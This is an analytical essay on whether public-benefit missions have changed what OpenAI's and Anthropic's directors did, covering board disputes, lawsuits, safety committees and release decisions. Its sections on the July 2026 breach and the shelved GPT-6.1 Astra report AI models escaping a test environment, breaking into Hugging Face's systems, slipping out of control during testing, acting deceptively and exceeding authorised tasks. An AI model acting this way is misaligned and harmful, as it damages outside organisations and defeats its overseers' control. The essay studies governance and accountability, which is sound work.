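These exits suggest that PBC status was a burden, but they don't necessarily mean that the mission ever stopped directors from doing something profitable. Companies don't usually hold a vote to remove a rule that has no effect on them, and Allbirds' board thought that PBC status might make it harder to raise money. The burden may still have been small. Lenders may simply have found the status unfamiliar, or the board may have wanted to avoid writing a report about conservation while buying computer chips.

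The exits are clearer evidence that a mission lasts only as long as the people with the votes want it to. Allbirds gave up its mission the first time it openly conflicted with the company's plan for survival. xAI gave up its mission after about 13 months, without having been in any such trouble.

A removable mission can still do some good if removing it attracts attention. Allbirds had to explain the removal in a public document, and seven weeks passed between its announcement and the vote, which gave customers and employees time to complain or leave. A private company such as xAI can take the same step unnoticed and continue to benefit from the reputation its former status gave it.

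For the same reason, the many PBCs that have kept their status don't prove that the form works. Most have probably never had to choose between their mission and a large sum of money, and those that did may have chosen the money without changing their charters. Because of the safe harbour, a board can usually neglect the company's mission while the company remains a PBC.

OpenAI and Anthropic have made it harder to drop the public benefit mission than Allbirds or xAI did. Their stockholders can't do so without the agreement of the OpenAI Foundation or, at Anthropic, of a director whom the trust helped to choose. Those barriers depend on people who are supposed to value the mission for its own sake, whereas Allbirds and xAI relied on stockholders.

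## Has the mission changed what OpenAI's directors did?

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, are supposed to value the mission for its own sake. Since 2023 they have had several occasions to put the mission ahead of money. None of these led to a court order, so the best available evidence that the mission changed what directors did would be a recorded veto or, failing that, a costly choice. In several of the episodes, it isn't clear that the directors made the decision.

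### November 2023: the board removes Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. OpenAI was not yet a PBC, and the directors owed their duties to a charity with no stockholders, so they had more legal freedom to put the mission first than a PBC's board has. Within five days they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four then left the board.

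The directors' later explanations mostly concerned Altman's honesty. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to remove him, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that he had withheld information from the board for years. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly misinformed them about the company's safety processes. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who also voted for the removal, testified in 2025 that he had written the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying.

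OpenAI's next board had the law firm WilmerHale review Altman's removal. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that a breakdown in trust had caused the decision, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the previous directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A board can't oversee safety if it doesn't believe what the chief executive tells it, so a director could have voted to remove Altman to protect the mission without objecting to any particular product. But the directors mentioned the mission in their announcement without giving an example of how Altman had endangered it.

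The mission came up more directly once the company's survival was in doubt. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner answered, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. The wording of the mission supports her, since it doesn't require OpenAI to build AGI itself. But the employees would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, with no charity in control. A director who cared only about humanity could therefore have voted to bring Altman back.

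The removal put at risk a company whose employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. However, WilmerHale found that the directors hadn't expected to destabilise OpenAI. If so, they didn't knowingly take that risk, which makes the removal weaker evidence of what they would give up for the mission.

The reversal is better evidence of who held power. Neither Microsoft nor the employees had a vote on the board, and no court overruled it. The directors gave in because the employees could leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them. Many employees also stood to make money from the share sale. Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had also voted for the removal, concluded in *The Economist* in May 2024 that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit. The restructuring agreements don't remove this weakness, since no charter can stop staff from resigning.

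### *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million. In his federal lawsuit, filed in August 2024, he argued that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had accepted that money for a charity and then turned the charity into a business that enriched them. OpenAI replied that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company under his control and was suing to slow a competitor.

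The attorney general normally brings a claim that a charity has broken its promises. Donors can sometimes sue too, for example if they attached conditions to a gift, so Musk had to show that he gave his money for a specific charitable purpose. He also named California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as a defendant. MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025) reports that Bonta asked the judge to release him from the case, partly because states have constitutional immunity from many federal lawsuits. Bonta, who had the clearest right to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose, stayed out of the main lawsuit about it and negotiated with the company instead.

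Some of the evidence suggested that OpenAI's leaders had long had doubts about the nonprofit. In a private journal from 2017, Brockman wrote that it would be a lie to say they were committed to the nonprofit if they became a "b-corp" three months later. OpenAI said Musk's lawyers had quoted the journal selectively.

In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict. The verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI's founders made a binding charitable promise or broke one. Musk said he would appeal, but he would have to overcome the finding that he sued too late before a court could decide that question. The sworn testimony of OpenAI's directors is more useful here than the verdict.

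### The committee that delayed two models

Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), testified at the trial that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also caused delays on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that there had been no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the testimony and calls it encouraging.

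Kolter's testimony under oath that his committee had delayed model releases is the closest thing to a recorded veto in OpenAI's history. The committee has the power to stop a release, and it owes its duty to the mission. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The delays may also predate the restructuring, because the committee has had its present authority since September 2024.

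Managers may not have pushed back because they accept the committee's authority even when obeying it hurts the business, or because the committee's requests were minor. If the committee wanted one more week to read some test results, an ordinary company's lawyers might have asked for the same thing. Holding back a finished model for three months while a competitor took customers would be strong evidence that the mission can bind OpenAI. The committee's minutes would presumably show whether its requests were minor, and OpenAI could publish the dates and reasons without revealing how its models work.

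Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, seemed to give the nonprofit a smaller role in his testimony. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he said that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain sees this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders have lost sight of the nonprofit's duty to oversee the company. That may read too much into an answer about research staff. Still, his description is odd, because the nonprofit board he chairs has a committee that can halt a release.

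### The July 2026 breach

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 27 June OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. After the models crashed an internal server, the company patched it and resumed this kind of testing on 7 July. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack, and realised this only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

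As far as is publicly known, staff and managers made all these decisions. OpenAI has said that the SSC is overseeing its investigation, but it has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. Kolter had not commented publicly on the safety incidents by early September, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

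The episode shows a gap in the mission-only rule, which limits only the reasons directors may use. The rule doesn't affect an engineer's decision to continue a test if no director hears about it. The SSC's power to halt releases didn't help either, because the models did their damage before OpenAI had released them. The committee's authority also covers how OpenAI develops models, so it could have required better monitoring of tests in advance. OpenAI has acknowledged that one of its main monitoring systems wasn't running on these tests.

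In August OpenAI paused many training and testing workloads until they met stricter security requirements. It also promised to update its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released Astra, a model with advanced hacking abilities, about a week later. The Safety and Security Committee has the final say on releases, so it presumably approved Astra, though OpenAI hasn't published the committee's reasons.

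The pause set OpenAI back, but it is weak evidence that the company made a sacrifice for its mission. By then OpenAI had attacked another company, which had reported the attack to law enforcement, and an ordinary business would probably have paused too. Models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, though Not For Private Gain describes OpenAI's incident as the most serious. A public benefit mission evidently didn't prevent the kind of mistake that Meta, an ordinary corporation, also made.

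### The shelved model

In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had not met OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters also summarised reporting by *The Wall Street Journal* that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

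This is the clearest case of OpenAI giving up a product for safety reasons. But management explained the decision by citing company standards rather than the mission, and neither the directors nor the SSC publicly took responsibility for it. The decision might have been one of the committee's interventions, or managers might have withdrawn the model because they expected the committee to reject it. The mission would have had some influence in either case, but management might equally have made the decision alone.

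OpenAI also had commercial reasons to shelve GPT-6.1. Businesses don't want to buy an AI agent that deceives them or does things they haven't authorised. California was already investigating the company, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, and another scandal could have been very expensive. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it lost perhaps a month or two of sales from a new model. Shelving GPT-6.1 cost OpenAI money, but a careful board interested only in profit might well have made the same choice.

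### Three dismissals

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the three deny this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside group that tests AI models, although talking to METR was his job. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

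The public accounts don't establish which side is right. A company that holds dangerous technology needs rules about confidential information, and a safety researcher can break them as easily as anyone else. The company could also use those rules to get rid of people who tell outsiders about its problems. Neither side says that directors made the decision or that the SSC reviewed it.

The SSC had a good reason to look into the dismissals, whoever was at fault, even though OpenAI could treat them as a personnel matter outside the mission-only rule. Its members are part-time directors who depend heavily on what staff tell them. If researchers become afraid to report bad news, the committee may approve a model without learning about its faults. Toner described a similar problem in 2023, when the directors felt they couldn't rely on what Altman told them about safety.

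OpenAI has since given outsiders more access. On 16 November it announced that four organisations, including METR, would examine from inside the company its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for discussions with employees, disputes and publication. Independent assessors could give the directors information that doesn't come through management, provided the directors see the findings in time to act on them.

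### Has OpenAI kept to the restructuring agreements?

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI on 20 of the commitments it had made to the attorneys general.

| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Mission unchanged; OpenAI Charter still published; SSC can delay releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Meetings with the attorneys general; training for directors who sit on both boards |
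| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Uncertain | 1 | Committees of independent directors |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only rule; resources for the nonprofit; independent majority on the company's board |
| Too early to rate | 2 | Second nonprofit-only director; annual mission report |

Even these critics didn't find a definite breach, but they had no evidence either way on the eight commitments they presumed OpenAI had kept. Outsiders can't check whether directors thought about money when they discussed a model's safety, though they can easily check that OpenAI still has its headquarters in San Francisco.

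OpenAI has since added a second nonprofit-only director, Paul Christiano, who joined on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that his appointment met the requirement but suspects that OpenAI was trying to improve its reputation after the breach. The California Attorney General's memorandum calls for "at least one current NFP director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board. "Current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, in which case an existing director would have had to leave the company's board. OpenAI met the requirement by adding a newcomer, so the overlap between the boards shrank less than it could have.

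Christiano was an unlikely choice if OpenAI only wanted good publicity. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said his appointment neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The Foundation knowingly gave a seat on its safety committee to someone who might embarrass the company, although he has only one vote.

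By early December, more than a year after the restructuring, there was no public sign of the first annual report on the mission. The memorandum requires reports "at least annually" but sets no date for the first one, so OpenAI could argue that it isn't late. That would be a weak justification for a long delay, because the report was supposed to let the public see how the new structure worked in practice. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to cover the SSC's interventions, what the committee knew before the July breach, and whether it reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

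The coalition also doubts that the Foundation has enough staff to oversee OpenAI Group. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mainly to give away money, and nobody has announced any hires to support the SSC. OpenAI Group must give the Foundation whatever staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide. A shortage of staff would therefore be largely the responsibility of the Foundation's directors, most of whom also sit on OpenAI Group's board.

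Some directors also have financial interests in companies that do business with OpenAI. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, evidence from the Musk case showed that Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras, a chip company, when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it about two months after the restructuring. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this part of a pattern of self-dealing. The shareholdings matter legally because a director with a personal stake could lose the safe harbour, but they don't on their own show that the men influenced the contract or that its terms were bad for OpenAI.

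### The attorneys general act

Both attorneys general have taken formal action over the July breach. California opened an investigation in September and had served a subpoena by the start of October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Delaware's Department of Justice also served an investigative subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). On 16 November, Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco.

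In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models without proper oversight despite knowing they were dangerous, and misled the public about its precautions. He blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". He also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

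OpenAI told CNBC that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem. It said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It also said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a difficulty that every major AI developer has identified (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No court has yet decided whether Bonta's allegations are true.

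Bonta's complaint accuses OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety, but its legal claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, which he could bring against an ordinary company. Neither claim requires him to prove what the directors were thinking, as he would probably have to do to enforce the mission-only rule. If he wins, a judge may protect the public by ordering OpenAI to change how it tests models, but could do so without deciding whether any director had neglected the mission.

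Bonta is also asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for a company worth more than a trillion dollars. If it instead counted each customer OpenAI misled, a million customers would bring the penalty to $2.5 billion. An order to change OpenAI's testing could matter more than either sum, because it could affect models that OpenAI hasn't built yet.

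In the complaint, Bonta cites a warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", which he attributes to current and former OpenAI employees. The same words appear in Christiano's statement on joining the Foundation's board, so Bonta's evidence against the Foundation includes a warning that one of its own directors has published.

The restructuring memorandum requires OpenAI to work with Bonta's office to provide "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission" before their regular meetings. If the company refused to describe the full range of its safety incidents, as Bonta alleges, he may also have a claim under the memorandum. The Foundation's directors would then have to explain what they had done to make the company cooperate.

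## Has the mission changed what Anthropic's directors did?

Unlike OpenAI's directors, Anthropic's don't appear to have testified in court about how they use their mission, so the evidence is mostly the company's public actions. In 2026 it refused a demand from the Pentagon, held back a model that was unusually good at hacking, and dropped a promise about when it would stop development. No court ordered any of this and no record of a veto has become public, so at best these decisions are costly choices, the third of the four kinds of evidence.

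### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept bans on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on a later court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told his department to put an "any lawful use" term in its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

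President Trump then said he had directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The contract was small for a company of Anthropic's size. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day, so the whole contract was worth little more than one day's sales at that rate (Anthropic was smaller in February). The designation threatened much more, because it also kept defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. According to Nolan, the company also warns there that customers may delay purchases or ask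 for extra protection in their contracts.

The litigation is easy to misread because the Pentagon relied on two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts.

| Court | Decided | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Federal district court, San Francisco | Temporary block in March 2026; ruled the first designation unlawful on 27 August | Any appeal by the government |
| Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Upheld the second designation, under a 2018 procurement law, by 2–1 on 25 September | Anthropic's request of 13 October for the full court to rehear the case |

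In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and wrote that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (quoted in Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The majority of a federal court in Washington thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude so that it would not do military work the contract allowed (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

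Anthropic's win in San Francisco didn't bring the business back. After Lin's ruling, a Pentagon official said Anthropic was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). MeriTalk reports that the ruling doesn't require the Pentagon to use Claude, and that the department had finished about two-thirds of its move to other systems by June. The full D.C. Circuit had not decided by 20 November whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects that it will, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

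Neither case is about the duties of Anthropic's directors. Huamani names Amodei as the person who refused. He is both a director and the chief executive, but no public account describes a board vote. The company said it objected to the two uses themselves, and the charter doesn't seem to have been part of its objection.

The refusal fits the mission fairly well. Both bans protect people who will never be Anthropic's customers, and the prospectus warns that governments could use AI to build surveillance states. But the surveillance ban, as the court described it, covers only Americans, and a duty to benefit humanity would presumably also count against mass surveillance of Germans or Indians. The ban therefore seems to come more from Amodei's view of what a democracy may do to its own citizens than from the charter.

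Anthropic also had commercial reasons to refuse. A weapon running on Claude that killed the wrong people could have ruined the company's reputation, and some of its researchers might have resigned. Still, a company that cared only about money would probably have signed to avoid a long fight with the federal government. It could have told its staff that the law already forbids the worst uses.

This refusal is the strongest evidence that Anthropic will give up money for reasons of principle, but it is weaker evidence that the charter bound anyone. An ordinary company's board could have backed the same refusal under the business judgment rule, and nothing suggests that Anthropic's directors wanted to sign but thought the mission prevented them.

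### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Those organisations were to use it to secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

The restriction seems to have been temporary. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The company gave up about two months of general sales, then sold a product that was less useful for some kinds of work.

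On the mission-based reading, Anthropic gave defenders time to repair their systems before criminals had the same tool. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) offers some support. In its foreword, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, writes that defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software before attackers could exploit them. She credits Claude in general, so Mythos Preview's share is unclear.

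A board interested only in profit could have made the same decision. Anthropic was months away from selling shares to the public, and if someone had used its newest model to attack a hospital, the company would have faced lawsuits and probably new laws. Calling a model too dangerous for general sale also advertises it to the companies most able to pay for it. The organisations with early access could build the model into their work and might become valuable customers later.

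Management probably decided on the restriction. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment and the release plan based on it are adequate. Sharma (2026) describes this process in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* and adds that a board committee helps oversee it. There is no public sign that the committee asked for the restriction. The episode is about as informative about the directors as OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, which also cost a month or two of sales and had an obvious business case.

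### The promise to stop

When Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. In February 2026 it withdrew its commitment to pause unilaterally (timeline in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). That same month, Amodei risked a great deal of business to keep two limits on military use. Many people concerned about AI safety thought the pause commitment was more important than those limits.

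There is a serious case that the change served the mission. If Anthropic pauses and its competitors don't, other developers, who may be less careful, will release equally powerful models anyway, and Anthropic will lose the money and standing it uses to do safety research and argue for regulation. Critics can answer that this was just as true in 2023, when the company made the promise. The difference by 2026 was that Anthropic had more to lose by pausing. Competition could weaken other safeguards in the same way. Sarah Kreps of Cornell, speaking to the Associated Press, asked whether American developers would rethink their guardrails as they face open Chinese models that will probably answer anything.

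Directors were more likely to have been involved in this decision than in the other two, because earlier versions of the policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). No director or trustee is known to have objected. The decision spared the company a possible sacrifice, so it can't count as a sacrifice for the mission. But it doesn't prove that the directors betrayed the mission, since they could have sincerely believed the argument about competitors. Anthropic had the same mission when it made the promise and when it withdrew it, which suggests that the mission didn't require either decision.

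The change also made the directors harder to check. An outsider could have compared a promise to pause with what the company did, but under the present policy much depends on whether management thinks a risk assessment is good enough.

One part of the new policy gives the trustees more power than they have under the charter. If Anthropic wants to go ahead mainly because its model would add little to the danger that other developers' systems already pose, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report, in which the company assesses the danger. This check is sensible because a company that is losing customers to its rivals will find the argument very attractive. But management presumably decides first whether a report relies heavily enough on the argument to need approval. Sharma asks who makes sure that the company obtains the approvals, and what happens if management,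 the board and the trust disagree. Anthropic can also rewrite the policy, as it did in February.

### What Anthropic tells investors

In its prospectus, Anthropic restates the balancing requirement but doesn't promise investors that the mission will come first. It warns that safety assessments may lead it to delay a model, restrict who can use it or keep it from general release, and says it decides case by case.

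Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" so that it sounds like a normal business. But securities law gives a company good reason to warn about anything that could hurt its revenue. A board that expected to give up tens of billions of dollars for humanity's sake would want to say so prominently, so that no investor could later claim to have been misled. If he is right, the mild wording suggests that Anthropic's lawyers, at least, don't expect a sacrifice on that scale, though they may also have thought that a warning about delayed and restricted models was enough.

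On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its competitors do, but it will slow the development of its most capable models only if the whole industry does the same. Anthropic co-founders had already joined other employees of leading AI companies, more than 1,100 people in all, in signing a July 2026 letter that asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026).

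Asking for a rule that would bind everyone is consistent with the mission. A company that slows down alone makes the whole sacrifice and may achieve little, whereas a common limit could reduce the danger without giving the market to the least careful developer. But a company that wanted to keep growing until somebody stopped it would also ask for such a rule. The signatories gave up little by signing the letter. They would have given stronger evidence that they were following the mission by committing Anthropic to slow down for a fixed period while it tried to persuade others to follow.

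Anthropic could afford a short delay. Sharma suggests that any AI company's finance chief should work out what a 90-day delay would cost before the board approves a launch. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion. Losing a whole quarter's revenue of $16.8 billion would equal about 13% of that, and the actual loss would be smaller because customers would keep paying for the existing models. A long pause would be harder to afford, because the company has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, which it can pay for only if sales keep growing fast. Those contracts may come to restrict the directors more than the charter does.

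The Public Benefit Report is meant to help outsiders judge for themselves. Daniela Amodei writes that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith", and the company assesses itself against five goals, from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits with everyone. Her examples include designing proteins for medicine and helping the World Health Organization report on an Ebola outbreak. These benefits are real, but they come from people using the product Anthropic sells. A reader would need to know what the company chose not to sell to learn whether the mission had ever overridden profit.

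### What insiders say

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and left the industry. According to The State of AI, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than any person. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Because he gave up those shares, his resignation was more clearly disinterested than anything the company has done. It is evidence of his convictions, but it doesn't show how the board acted.

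Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, had already resigned in February with a letter saying that "the world is in peril".

Senior colleagues mostly agreed with Coxon about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Cal Newport quotes more of the reply, in which Hubinger said he believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Fortune (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, another team leader, said in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

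Anthropic itself had not responded by the following day, according to Stanciuc. In the prospectus it filed seven weeks later, Anthropic stated its position that slowing down has to be a joint effort, which may be the closest it has come to an answer.

Anthropic and its critic Coxon broadly agree about the size of the risk. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the probability of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. The two sides disagree about whether someone who believes this should keep building AI. Coxon thinks that taking part in the race makes disaster more likely, while those who stay think the race would go on without them and end worse. The charter can't settle this disagreement, because its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and both sides can claim to take that benefit seriously.

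Marks's remark is still awkward for the directors. Anthropic adopted its structure so that commercial pressure wouldn't decide safety questions, and Marks, who leads a team there, lists that pressure among the reasons the work continues. He was describing AI developers in general and didn't accuse Anthropic's board of ignoring the mission.

### Has the trust ever stepped in?

There appears to be no public record of the LTBT, or a director it elected, blocking or changing a decision at Anthropic, including the decisions to refuse the Pentagon, restrict Mythos Preview and rewrite the safety policy. The trust's only known acts are choosing directors and trustees.

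The trust may be acting out of public view, since, as loops notes, it doesn't have to make any public filings. Trustees worried about a model would most likely raise it privately with Amodei or with a director, and if he agreed to wait a month, neither side would have much reason to announce it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a trust that regularly influenced the company would have a 10% chance of leaving public evidence of that influence within three years, and that an inactive trust would have no chance of leaving any. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should, after three years without such evidence, lower their estimate of the probability that the trust is influential from 50% to about 47%.

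OpenAI's history is a reason to take those figures seriously. The public learned that its safety committee had formally delayed two models only because Elon Musk sued and the committee's chair had to answer questions under oath. Before that, an outsider would have found no more public evidence of such delays at OpenAI than at Anthropic.

The silence isn't evidence in the trust's favour either. Its directors were a majority of the board for only a few weeks in the spring of 2026, and a trust that had never objected to anything would look the same from outside. Litigation is unlikely to reveal much. Outside stockholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year, and they must keep it until the case ends. According to Sharma, the calculation excludes the founders' special share and any shares the trustees own, but includes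 the founders' ordinary shares. Those alone come to about 1.7 billion, so the minimum is at least about 170 million shares, worth $14 billion at the offering price. The trustees, the company and the founders can enforce the agreement without meeting that minimum, but their own conduct is in question.

Anthropic could make the record much clearer, without revealing anything about how its models work, by publishing how many Risk Reports have gone to the trust for approval and how many the trustees sent back.
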